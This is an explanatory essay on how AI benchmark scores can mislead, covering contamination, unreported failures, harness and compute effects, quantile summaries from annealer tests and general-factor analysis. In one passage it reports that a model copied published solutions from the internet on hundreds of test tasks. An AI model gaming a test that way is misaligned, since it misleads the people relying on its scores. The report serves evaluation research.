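Most AI benchmarks are meant to show more than that a model can solve some problems of a given kind. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models, and about a quarter relied on convenience sampling, which means using tasks that were easy to obtain. For example, a benchmark might reuse questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such exams use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score may not predict how well a model handles awkward numbers. A convenience sample can still resemble the tasks it is meant to represent, but users can't tell how closely.

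Even a well-chosen sample loses value if the tasks leak into training data. Researchers can measure this contamination by writing new tasks that match the old ones. In 2024, a team at Scale AI wrote over a thousand new school arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular public benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which showed contamination, but the leading models lost very little, so contamination didn't explain their high scores.

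The evidence is more worrying for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from public Python projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model hasn't seen. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang and colleagues gave models only the bug report, not the code, and asked which file was faulty. The best result was 76% correct on SWE-bench Verified, but 53% on projects outside the benchmark. Memorization probably accounts for much of the difference, though the file names in famous projects may also be easier to guess.

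OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 for two reasons. First, it audited 138 tasks that its models often failed and found that at least 59% of them had tests that could reject a correct fix. Second, it found that every leading model it checked could reproduce the original fix, or details of the task's wording, for some tasks.

These faults push scores in opposite directions. The flawed tests affect about 82 of the 500 tasks, so a perfect programmer could lose up to 16 points. Contamination raises scores by an unknown amount. If a model improved from 78% to 81%, it might have become better at programming or remembered the answers the faulty tests accept. Attributing all the high scores to memory would also be a guess.

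### The 372 problems

Even if every task is sound, a vendor can mislead by publishing only the successes. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results from an unreleased model. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, pointed out that there was no news of how many other problems the model had failed to solve. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the ten successes came from 12 attempts or 12,000.

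OpenAI's next large release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. This time OpenAI also said how many problems it had given the model, about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9.3% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Counting only full solutions, the model solved about 234 problems, or 5.9% of those it attempted.

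The achievement is still considerable given both figures. These were open problems in research mathematics, and one of the manuscripts proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had ruled out zeros in a strip of fixed width before. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so the model mostly proved or disproved general statements by argument rather than by searching for exceptions. Human mathematicians rarely publish their failed attempts either, so we can't say whether 9.3% is better than a good department would manage on the same list.

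With the denominator, someone with a similar problem has an idea of what to expect. About one attempt in eleven (9.3%) produced something worth publishing. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so the 9.3% is close to a rate per attempt. The zeta result shouldn't count towards a rate for single prompts because, as Leech and colleagues note, OpenAI said that it did not come from the standard procedure.

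The number of problems attempted is much more useful with a description of those problems. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%. The lower rate in October doesn't necessarily mean the model had got worse, because the second list of problems may have been harder. The overall rate can also hide large differences between fields. Suppose the 4,000 problems were split equally among four fields, and the model solved 300, 60, 12 and none of them. The overall rate would still be 9.3%, but the rates for the fields would be 30%, 6%, 1.2% and zero. If the last field were geometry, the average would badly mislead a geometer. To check for such differences, readers need the failed problems as well as the solved ones, sorted by field.

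A vendor might also point to the breadth of the successes. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* had already announced in September that the model had resolved more than 100 open problems "across most areas of mathematics". This is strong evidence of general mathematical capability, because a program that could only do combinatorics would not have solved problems in so many areas.

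Success across several areas of mathematics is much weaker evidence of general capability at work than of general mathematical ability. Problems in number theory and geometry have different subject matter, but both come fully stated in writing. The solver needs no facts from a particular office, doesn't have to ask anyone what they meant, and can fail without doing any damage. A purchasing plan, unlike a correct proof, can become wrong when a supplier raises its prices. Similarly, random, planted and planar problems differ a great deal to a physicist, but they are all Ising problems. The long chains of reasoning that mathematics requires may well help with other work, but how much they help has to be measured on that work.

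None of this reduces the value of the mathematics, which is a separate question from how broad the AI's capability is. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical uses for the results, but has no doubt that the ideas in them would eventually lead to some.

Two other efforts fixed their lists of problems in advance. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten unpublished problems from their own research in a project called First Proof. *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* (Harvey, 2026) reported that OpenAI had solved five. Because the problems were unpublished, the model could not have seen their solutions in its training material. But ten problems are so few that, even if they had been a random sample, five successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* looked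 forward to "a more rigorous experiment and evaluation framework".

Epoch AI's benchmark of open problems has a declared procedure as well as a fixed list. Epoch AI runs each model four times on every problem, so it records failures as well as successes. Each run is limited to one million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* makes clear that the list is biased, because it includes only problems whose solutions a program can check. A model could do well on it and still be poor at developing a new theory.

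### How to draw a fair sample

The following procedure combines ordinary survey sampling with the lessons of the annealer tests. AI evaluators have not adopted it as a standard.

The testers first define the population of tasks in enough detail that a stranger could list its members. For Clerion 3, the invented office product, the population is the tasks in the 50 firms' logs, say 60,000 of them. The testers write down any exclusions, such as tasks that involve medical records, before they run the system.

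The testers should then draw tasks from the list at random, because people asked to choose "typical" tasks tend to choose tidy ones. Suppose that in 30% of the logged tasks, a document is missing or a colleague has to explain something. Clerion 3 does acceptable work on 50% of those tasks and 92% of the tidy ones. A vendor that tests only tidy tasks will report 92%. A large random sample will give a figure close to 0.7 × 92 + 0.3 × 50 = 79.4%, just under the 80% that the vendor promised. If the testers take equal numbers of tasks from each department, they also have to weight the results by how many tasks each department logs.

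Crafted tasks can still go into the test as a separate group. They are the best way to examine something rare, such as an invoice that a fraudster has altered. Their results should stay out of the overall rate, because a sample that is half fraud would not represent the invoices most firms receive.

The testers should hold some tasks back. They could draw 800, use 400 now and keep the other 400 from the vendor until the next version arrives. If that version scores 91% on the used tasks and 82% on the fresh ones, the 9-point gap is larger than chance would usually produce between two random samples of that size. The vendor has probably trained on the used tasks or tuned the product to them. If it scores 91% on both, the improvement is much easier to believe.

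Vendors should publish every result, including failures and crashed runs. If Clerion 3 completes 320 of 400 tasks and crashes on 30, its rate is 80%. A vendor that leaves out the crashes can report 320 out of 370, or 86%. The same rule applies to whole benchmarks. If a new version is only as good as the old one and the vendor runs both on 20 benchmarks, chance alone will put the new version ahead on about ten. If the vendor reports only those ten, the new version will appear to have improved across the whole range of tests.

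## Count the time, money, software and human help behind a score

A vendor that publishes every failure can still leave out most of the resources its successes required. In the earlier example of time to solution, 459 annealing runs took about 9.2 milliseconds. Someone who sent that problem to a D-Wave Two would have waited at least six times as long, because programming the chip and reading out the answers also take time.

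### Annealing time and wall-clock time

Rønnow and colleagues reported both kinds of time. Pure annealing time is the number of runs multiplied by the length of each. Wall-clock time covers everything needed to get an answer:

T = G × tₚ + R × tᵣ

Here tₚ is the time it takes to program the problem into the chip, G is the number of times the operator does so, R is the number of runs, and tᵣ is the time for one run, including readout. For problems with 503 spins, the measured times were 16.6 milliseconds for programming and 90.5 microseconds per run, of which annealing took only 20 microseconds. If the operator programs the problem once, 459 runs take 16.6 + 41.5 = 58.1 milliseconds.

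Programming takes nearly as long for a tiny problem as for a large one, which can hide how quickly problems get harder. Suppose an annealer needs 16 runs for a problem with 126 spins and 1,600 runs for one with 503, and the operator programs each problem 16 times. Pure annealing time rises a hundredfold, from 0.32 to 32 milliseconds, but wall-clock time rises only from 251 to 410 milliseconds because most of it is programming. Rønnow and colleagues found that programming time masked an exponential increase in their own measurements. On a larger chip with harder problems, the runs would eventually take up most of the time and the increase would show.

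The result also depended on how time was measured. In annealing time alone, the D-Wave Two was up to ten times faster than simulated annealing on some of the largest instances, though at least a hundred times slower on many others. Most of that advantage disappeared in wall-clock time, which includes programming the chip. A physicist who wants to predict how future chips will perform has good reason to use annealing time, but wall-clock time is more relevant to a customer, who has to wait for the whole process.

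### Several encodings of one problem

The operator programs the same problem several times because the chip's couplings differ from the intended values by about 5%. These errors can change which arrangement of spins has the lowest energy. For any qubit, the operator can swap which physical state counts as +1 and reverse the signs of its field and couplings. This produces a mathematically equivalent version of the problem, which physicists call a gauge, and the errors affect each version differently.

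Suppose the annealer succeeds on 0.1% of runs with one encoding and 5% with another, and nobody knows beforehand which is better. If the operator makes all 200 runs with the worse encoding, the chance of at least one success is 18%. If the operator makes 100 runs with each, the chance is 99.5%. The second encoding is worth using, but programming it adds 16.6 milliseconds to a job that would otherwise take about 35. With 16 encodings, programming alone takes 266 milliseconds. A tester who words a question in 16 ways and counts an AI system's best answer should likewise count the time spent on all 16.

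### More hardware for larger problems

An annealer uses 100 qubits for a problem with 100 spins and 500 qubits for one with 500. An ordinary processor running simulated annealing stays the same size and updates the spins in turn, so each pass through them takes time proportional to N, the number of spins. The annealer's qubits all change at once, so the ratio of classical time to annealer time, C(N)/Q(N), can grow with N simply because the annealer uses more hardware.

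To remove this effect, Rønnow and colleagues imagined a classical chip with one small processor for each spin. In the D-Wave Two's wiring, the spins fall into two groups, and no spin is coupled to another in its own group. The imagined chip could update each group all at once, so a full pass would take the same time at any size. Its total time would be proportional to C(N)/N, which gives a corrected speedup of

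S(N) ∝ (1/N) × C(N)/Q(N)

A second argument leads to the same correction. A chip with M qubits has room for about M/N copies of a problem with N spins, and an operator using the whole chip would run them all at once. Four copies give four chances of success per run, so the 459 runs in the earlier example fall to 115. The annealer's true time at size N is therefore Q(N) divided by M/N, and the speedup is C(N)/Q(N) multiplied by M/N. Since M is fixed, the correction factor is again proportional to 1/N.

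For example, a speedup might grow from 10 to 40 as problems go from 128 to 512 spins on a 512-qubit chip. The correction multiplies the 10 by 4 and the 40 by 1, so both become 40, which means all of the apparent growth came from using more of the chip.

Denchev and colleagues agreed that a fair comparison must allow for this, but did not apply the correction to their 100-million-fold result. They expected future chips to have denser connections, which would limit how many spins classical hardware could update at once. Even dividing by all 945 spins would have reduced their figure only from 180 million to about 190,000. But that figure was for a single core. Simulated annealing's billion runs are independent, so a million cores could finish the 110 days of work in about ten seconds, at considerable expense. Similarly, an AI vendor can truthfully say that its system finished a job in ten minutes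 when 1,000 copies were running at once, using about 167 hours of computing in total.

### Repeated attempts need a way to pick the right one

An AI system that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 96.6% chance (1 − 0.9³²) of getting at least one right answer in 32 attempts, by the same formula used for repeated annealing runs.

This assumes that the attempts are independent and that every task has the same 10% chance of being solved on each attempt. If the system instead always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, 32 attempts still solve only 10% of the tasks. Testers have to run the same tasks repeatedly to find out which is the case.

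Someone also has to pick the right answer out of the 32. Most office work has no check as cheap and reliable as an annealer's energy calculation, so the result depends on who or what does the picking:

| How one of the 32 answers is picked | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|
| A program that recognises right answers without error | 96.6% |
| A program that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones | 68.5% |
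| A random choice | 10% |

In the second row, even unlimited attempts would not raise the result above 69%, because wrong answers would continue to pass the check at the same rate. A person who can recognise a right answer would reach 96.6%, but would read about ten answers on average before finding one. At 12 minutes per answer, that would take about two hours, possibly longer than doing the task. Repeated attempts should therefore count in full only where checking is reliable and takes little time or money. Elsewhere, the score should include the checker's errors and the time and money spent on checking.

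### What o3's two scores cost

The best-known AI result with two budgets is that of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives its results on 100 private puzzles from ARC-AGI-1:

| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
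| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

ARC Prize has revised the prices more than once, so the dollar amounts differ between accounts. At these prices, the larger budget cost an extra $453,000 and led to about 12 more solved puzzles, or roughly $38,000 each. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

Both scores are legitimate. The higher one shows what o3 could do when cost hardly mattered, which helps predict what will be affordable in a few years. ARC Prize also argued, plausibly, that no amount of computing would have got an older model like GPT-4 to these scores. But OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so how much it helped is unknown.

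The o3 that customers got in April 2025 was a different model from the one that scored 87.5%. It had not been trained directly on the puzzles and ran with less computing power. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those were right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the puzzles it answered first tended to be easier. If the missing answers counted as wrong, the score would be 30%.

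### How much the harness changes

The software around a model, called its harness, can affect its score as much as the budget does. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The improved harness retried failed steps and shortened the text the model had to keep track of, while the minimal one did neither. The full harness did both, and it also had the model check its work, detected when the model was repeating itself and could return to an earlier state.

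| Tasks solved | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |

Changing the harness moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by only 2.5 to 5. A different model scored highest in each harness. The harness effect is fairly convincing, but the changes in ranking are not, since Kimi K2.6's lead in the middle column is half a point, or one success in 200 runs. Zhang and colleagues also chose these models because they were close on a leaderboard, so small differences between them were to be expected.

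*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result from a larger test, which ran three models in three widely used harnesses on 642 programming tasks. Two of the models' scores varied by less than 2 points between harnesses, and the third's by 7.5. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success and the model 2.7%. Most of the rest came from the tasks and from chance. Two of the models scored at least 96% in every harness but one, which left little room for a good harness to help. All three harnesses were also finished products, unlike Zhang and colleagues' minimal one. Together, the two studies suggest that replacing a bare harness with a good one matters a lot, but switching between good harnesses often matters little.

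Token use can depend on the harness, even when success rates are similar. In Dan and colleagues' test, Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 1.3 million in another, with nearly the same success rate. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, reported a fortyfold difference in tokens between two harnesses whose success rates were within 8 points. They warn that the harnesses may count tokens differently, which may explain part of the gap.

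A harness can also contain data from the test itself. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) discarded all their results from one harness for τ-bench, a customer-service test, after finding that test data had leaked into it. Internet access can also let a model find the answers. Dan and colleagues describe a model that copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the site hosting the solutions was blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

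### A weak set-up can hide what a model can do

Testers can also make a system look worse than it is by giving it a poor harness or too small a budget, which AI researchers call under-elicitation. Experienced testers did this in late 2025 with CORE-Bench, which measures whether an AI system can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The CORE-Bench team had run Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in its own harness. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher, then ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming. According to the leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, his result "drastically outperforms" the first, especially after the team corrected some grading errors by hand. Within days, the team announced that *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

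Reproducing the papers took both the newer model and a harness that suited it. The leaderboard's *Claude Code* page gives Opus 4.5 a score of 78% in that harness and the older Opus 4.1 only 42%, although the older model's runs cost nearly four times as much.

A vendor's own harness is not always the best one, however. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails too often. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's standard harnesses with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither company's harness did better than METR's for the two models tested. Higher reasoning effort doesn't always help either, and it lowered accuracy in most of the comparisons Kapoor and colleagues made.

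A tester can often work out the most that a small budget could have lowered a score. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task, and 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 642 runs reached that limit. Of these, 65 passed anyway on the work done by then. More time could have helped only the other 13 to pass, which would have raised the score by at most 2 percentage points. If 200 runs had failed at the time limit, the score would have been a poor measure of the model's ability.

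These cases suggest a standard for negative results, though AI evaluators have not agreed on one. Before concluding that a model can't do something, testers should try at least two good harnesses, including one chosen by the vendor, and check whether a larger budget changes the result. Without these checks, they have shown only that the model failed with one set-up.

### Whether to judge the model or the whole system

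Researchers disagree about what a score should describe. Vats and Golev want leaderboards to rank model-harness pairs, since a programmer pays for and supervises the pair. Zhang and colleagues accept this for deployed products, but argue that a ranking of models is misleading unless testers use the same harness for every model or vary it systematically.

*PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long workflows in several languages, shows how much a model's score can depend on the software that runs it. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 92% of tasks in Claude Code but 70% in Codex, OpenAI's harness. GLM-5.1 completed about 78% in both. Opus is therefore the better choice for a firm that uses Claude Code and GLM for one that uses Codex, so results from one harness alone don't show which model is better.

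Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculated how far rankings can be trusted on each of nine benchmarks. Their measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the ranking would stay the same under other test conditions. For fixed pairs of model and harness it was at least 0.935 on every benchmark. For models it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, because most benchmarks had results from only two or three harnesses. Adding tasks doesn't solve this. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking can rise only as far as

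V / (V + W/h)

where V is how much the models truly differ, W is how much their advantages depend on the harness, and h is the number of harnesses. If V and W are equal, two harnesses give a limit of 0.67 and ten give 0.91.

The right unit therefore depends on the claim. A firm that wants to buy an office assistant should judge the whole product, including its harness, because that is what its staff will use. To show that a model is better than its rivals, a vendor needs results from several harnesses. To show general capability, the vendor should also use the same harness across the whole task population. Otherwise engineers could write a separate harness for each kind of task, and part of the system's apparent breadth would come from their work. ARC Prize (2025) reports, for example, that a harness from a company called Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, and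 the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. ARC Prize lists such results in a separate category and notes that the harnesses it has seen so far are specific to one domain.

### What to disclose

Zhang and colleagues propose that every score come with a "Harness Card" that describes the software, its limits and any steps a person must approve. The list below adds the attempts, the selection rule and the cost, which matter just as much in the annealer dispute. The list is a proposal, not an accepted standard. Its entries are for a test of Clerion 3, the invented office product, on 400 purchasing tasks.

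| Item | Entry for Clerion 3 |
|---|---|
| Model version | The release of 4 May, unchanged during the test |
| Harness | The one sold to customers, with its settings published |
| Tools | Email and the firm's purchasing software, without internet access |
| Reasoning effort | High |
| Attempts | Five per task |
| Selection rule | A purchasing clerk reads all five and submits the best |
| Task-specific tuning | 150 hours of engineers' time to connect the purchasing software |
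| Human intervention | 12 minutes of the clerk's time per task |
| Cost | $30 of computing and $8 for the clerk per task, plus $15,000 for the engineers |

Reviewers accept 84% of the submitted work, and 71% when the vendor submits only the first attempt. If the attempts were independent, at least one of five would be acceptable on 99.8% of tasks, so Clerion 3 must be failing repeatedly on the same tasks.

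The original claim set a budget of $50 per task. The engineers' work adds $37.50 per task when spread over the 400 test tasks, which brings the total to $75.50. A firm with 10,000 such tasks a year would pay only $1.50 per task for that work in the first year, for a total of $39.50. The vendor can therefore claim 84% within budget for large firms that have a clerk choose among five drafts, and 71% for Clerion 3 working alone.

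## Measure the spread of results across tasks

Clerion 3, the invented office product, got 84% of its purchasing work accepted but kept failing on the same tasks. A firm would want to know which tasks those were, and the overall acceptance rate doesn't identify them. Physicists had the same problem with annealers, because a machine might solve one spin glass in a few runs and need thousands for another of the same size. Rønnow and colleagues described two ways to summarise such results, which can make the same measurements look very different.

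### Two ways to summarise many problems

One way to calculate speedup across a set of problems is to take the ratio of quantiles. A quantile is the value that a given share of results fall below, so the median is the 50% quantile. The tester sorts the classical times and the device's times separately, each from shortest to longest, then divides the classical time at a given position by the device's time at the same position. The two times may come from different problems.

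The other way is the quantiles of the ratio. The tester divides the classical time by the device's time for each problem first, and then sorts the results. A toy case with three problems shows the difference:

| Problem | Classical time | Device time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| C | 100 | 1 | 100 |

The device is 100 times faster on problem C and 100 times slower on problem A, but the ratio of quantiles doesn't show this difference. Both lists of times, once sorted, are 1, 10, 100, so the ratio is 1 at every position.

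The ratio of quantiles is the right measure for someone who has to solve nearly every problem. Nobody knows beforehand how hard an instance is, and an annealer's operator can't stop early because they can't tell whether the best answer so far is the best possible. To solve 99% of instances, the operator has to give every instance as many runs as the hardest of that 99% needs. If half the instances need 7 runs or fewer but the 99% quantile is 4,603, every instance gets 4,603. Rønnow and colleagues therefore look at the high quantiles when they judge a machine as an optimiser.

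The quantiles of the ratio show whether the device is better on some problems. They matter to physicists and to a customer who can recognise problems like C in advance. That customer could send A to the classical program and C to the device, and finish all three problems in 12 units of time instead of the 111 that either machine would take alone.

Averaging the ratios is a mistake, because either machine can appear faster depending on which time is divided by the other. The three speedups, classical time divided by device time, average about 34 in favour of the device. Dividing device time by classical time also gives an average of about 34, but in favour of the classical program.

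### The D-Wave Two, instance by instance

Rønnow and colleagues made both comparisons with simulated annealing. The mixed results mentioned earlier, with the D-Wave Two ranging from up to 10 times faster to at least 100 times slower, came from comparing individual problems with 503 spins. The D-Wave Two failed to solve some of these problems in 10,000 runs per encoding, while simulated annealing solved them all.

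They then looked at how each kind of ratio changed with problem size, after correcting for the extra hardware that larger problems use. The ratio of quantiles mostly rose at first, but on the larger problems it fell for quantiles from the median up to the hardest 1%. On this basis, they found no speedup over the whole set.

The quantiles of the ratio were more mixed. With couplings of plus or minus one, the ratio kept rising with problem size on the instances where the annealer did best. With couplings drawn from 14 possible values it fell, and a third set with six values also gave no evidence of a speedup. The rising trend may come from the machine's shortest run, 20 microseconds, which was longer than small problems needed. This makes the annealer's trend look too good, so it casts doubt on the rising ratio but not on the falling ones, provided that larger problems need longer runs, as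 they did in the simulations.

By definition, the high quantiles of the ratio also consist of the instances that turned out best for the annealer. A customer could benefit from them only by recognising similar instances before running them.

### Two systems that both average 70%

Suppose testers try two invented AI systems on ten kinds of office work. System A scores between 66% and 74% on each. System B scores 98, 97, 96, 95, 92, 85, 62, 40, 25 and 10%. Both average 70%, but other summaries tell them apart:

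| Summary | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70% | 70% |
| Lowest decile (here, the worst kind of work out of ten) | 66% | 10% |
| Kinds of work at 60% or above | 10 | 7 |
| Kinds of work at 90% or above | 0 | 5 |

The mean is a fair guide for a firm whose work is spread evenly over the ten kinds and whose mistakes are easy to fix. For other firms it can be far off. If 80% of a firm's tasks belong to System B's five best kinds, System B will complete about 85% of the firm's work. If only 20% do, it will complete about 55%. System A would complete roughly 70% of the work at either firm.

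The lowest decile suits a firm that can't choose which work arrives, but chance makes it look worse than it is. Suppose a third system has a true success rate of 70% on each of the ten kinds of work. If testers give it 40 tasks of each kind, its worst result will average about 59% by chance alone. With 400 tasks of each kind, it will average about 66 or 67%. Testers should therefore repeat the weakest kind with fresh tasks. An unlucky 59% will usually rise towards 70%, while System B's 10% will stay near 10%.

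Which system passes more kinds of task again depends on the threshold, with System A ahead at 60% and System B at 90%. It also depends on how the tasks are grouped. If System B's three weakest kinds all involve spreadsheets, its vendor could merge them into one and report that the system passes seven kinds out of eight at 60%. Both the threshold and the list of kinds therefore have to be settled before the test.

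Even together, these summaries can miss differences between systems. Another system could get the same ten scores as System B, but on different tasks. Its mean, lowest decile and counts would match System B's, yet it might be bad at everything System B does well. As with the toy annealer problems, only comparing the systems on each kind of task would reveal this, which is the reason to publish the whole capability profile.

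### The case for a general factor

A vendor might argue that profiles hardly matter, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Psychologists found the same pattern in people's test scores over a century ago and explained it with a general factor, a single underlying ability that contributes to every test.

Factor analysis is the usual way to look for one. It starts with a table of scores, one row per model and one column per benchmark, and supposes that each score has three parts:

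score of model i on benchmark j = mⱼ + λⱼgᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here mⱼ is the benchmark's average score, gᵢ is the model's general level, λⱼ (the loading) is how strongly the benchmark depends on that level, and eᵢⱼ is the remainder. If the scores are put on a standard scale, the correlation between any two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 give correlations of 0.81, 0.72 and 0.72. In practice, the analyst estimates the loadings from the observed correlations. The square of a loading is the share of a benchmark's variation that the general factor accounts for, and in this example it averages 75%. If no set of loadings fits the correlations, the analyst needs more than one factor.

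Early studies of language models disagreed about how many factors were needed to explain the variation in results. David Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analysed leaderboards with more than a thousand models and found one factor that accounted for about 85% of the variation. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object that such factors are hard to interpret and depend strongly on which models and benchmarks are included. That dependence would explain why the early studies disagreed.

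The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a single dimension from the start. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and chooses them so that the expected scores

1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

come as close as possible to the real ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. This lets Epoch AI compare models that never took the same tests. But the index can't be evidence that capability has only one dimension, since it would produce one number per model either way.

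Epoch AI also calculates the index for separate fields, where models can rank differently than they do overall. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Gaps this small need some caution, because *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166, not 164.

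Even a perfect general factor would not show that any particular model is broad. Suppose five models score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% on legal questions, and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5% at running a warehouse. The correlation is 1, and one factor explains all the variation in scores, yet the best model still fails at 95% of the warehouse work. Correlations depend on how models compare with each other, so they don't show how well any of them does. A benchmark on which every model scores zero would be the best evidence of a gap, but it drops out of the analysis because its scores don't vary.

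The correlations may also have a cause outside the models. Newer models are usually built with more computing power and training data, which tends to raise all their scores together. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies are correlated for a similar reason, since both increase with age. If the table included chess engines and protein-folding programs, the correlations would be much weaker.

The general factor is still useful for predicting scores. If scores on ten benchmarks usually correlate and a model does well on nine of them, it will probably do well on the tenth. This prediction is less reliable when the vendor has prepared the model for those nine.

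### Rating what each task demands

Zhou and colleagues wanted to predict results on individual tasks. An average score is a poor guide to these. In their example, the model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, but that figure gives the same forecast for the easiest problem as for the hardest.

Their method first rates the tasks on 18 scales, each running from 0 for no demand up to 5 and beyond. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and working out what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge. One covers how unusual a task is, because a model may have memorised a familiar one, and the last covers volume, or how much work the task involves. Written descriptions with examples define every level, and a language model uses them to rate each task. A story in which Sally looks for her marble in the wrong place because Anne moved it while she was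 away might rate 4 for working out what other people believe and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 test questions this way and tested 15 language models. For each model and each scale, they plotted the success rate against the level the questions demanded. Each curve shows roughly what level the model can handle, and the 18 levels together make up the model's ability profile.

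The tester predicts a result by comparing the system's ability with the task's demand on each scale. In one example, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2. Comparing averages would suggest that it should succeed, since its average ability is 2.25 and the task's average demand is 1.25.

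Predictions from the demand levels were better than those from less transparent methods, especially on benchmarks new to the predictor. The profiles also showed that models improve unevenly. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training models to reason at length improved logical and quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, the understanding of other minds. Many benchmarks required abilities their designers had not meant to test, so a low score on a "mathematics" benchmark may partly reflect poor reading. *Scales++* (2025) has since used the scales to choose small sets of questions to stand in for a full benchmark.

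One advantage over factor analysis is that a model's profile doesn't depend on which other models are in the study. But most of the evidence comes from benchmark questions answered by models that are now old, and a long office job may demand something that none of the 18 scales covers.

To test a claim of general capability, testers could rate the abilities each task in the population demands before running the system. Suppose 9,000 of the 60,000 tasks in Clerion 3's logs require level 4 ability to understand other minds, such as working out what an angry supplier wants, and Clerion 3 can handle only up to level 3. The testers can predict that it will struggle with those tasks, which are 15% of the work, and draw extra tasks from that group to check. If the prediction holds, a firm can send such tasks to its staff from the start, much as the customer with two machines routed problems A and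 C.

### How uneven current systems are

Anthropic's results for its newest model, Fable 5.2, differ a lot between two well-known tests. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 74.2%, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic disciplines. It scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. This score is the share of projects on which reviewers judged the model's work at least as good as the professional's.

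The makers of either test could have raised or lowered its scores by choosing different tasks, so the 33-point difference doesn't measure unevenness. Comparing each score with what people achieve is more informative. Probably no one working alone could score 74% on Humanity's Last Exam, because no one is an expert in so many subjects. The Remote Labor Index uses professionals' work as its standard, so those professionals would score about 100% on their own projects. Fable 5.2 is therefore well ahead of any one person on the first test and well behind the specialists on the second. The second gap is closing fast. The best system scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025.

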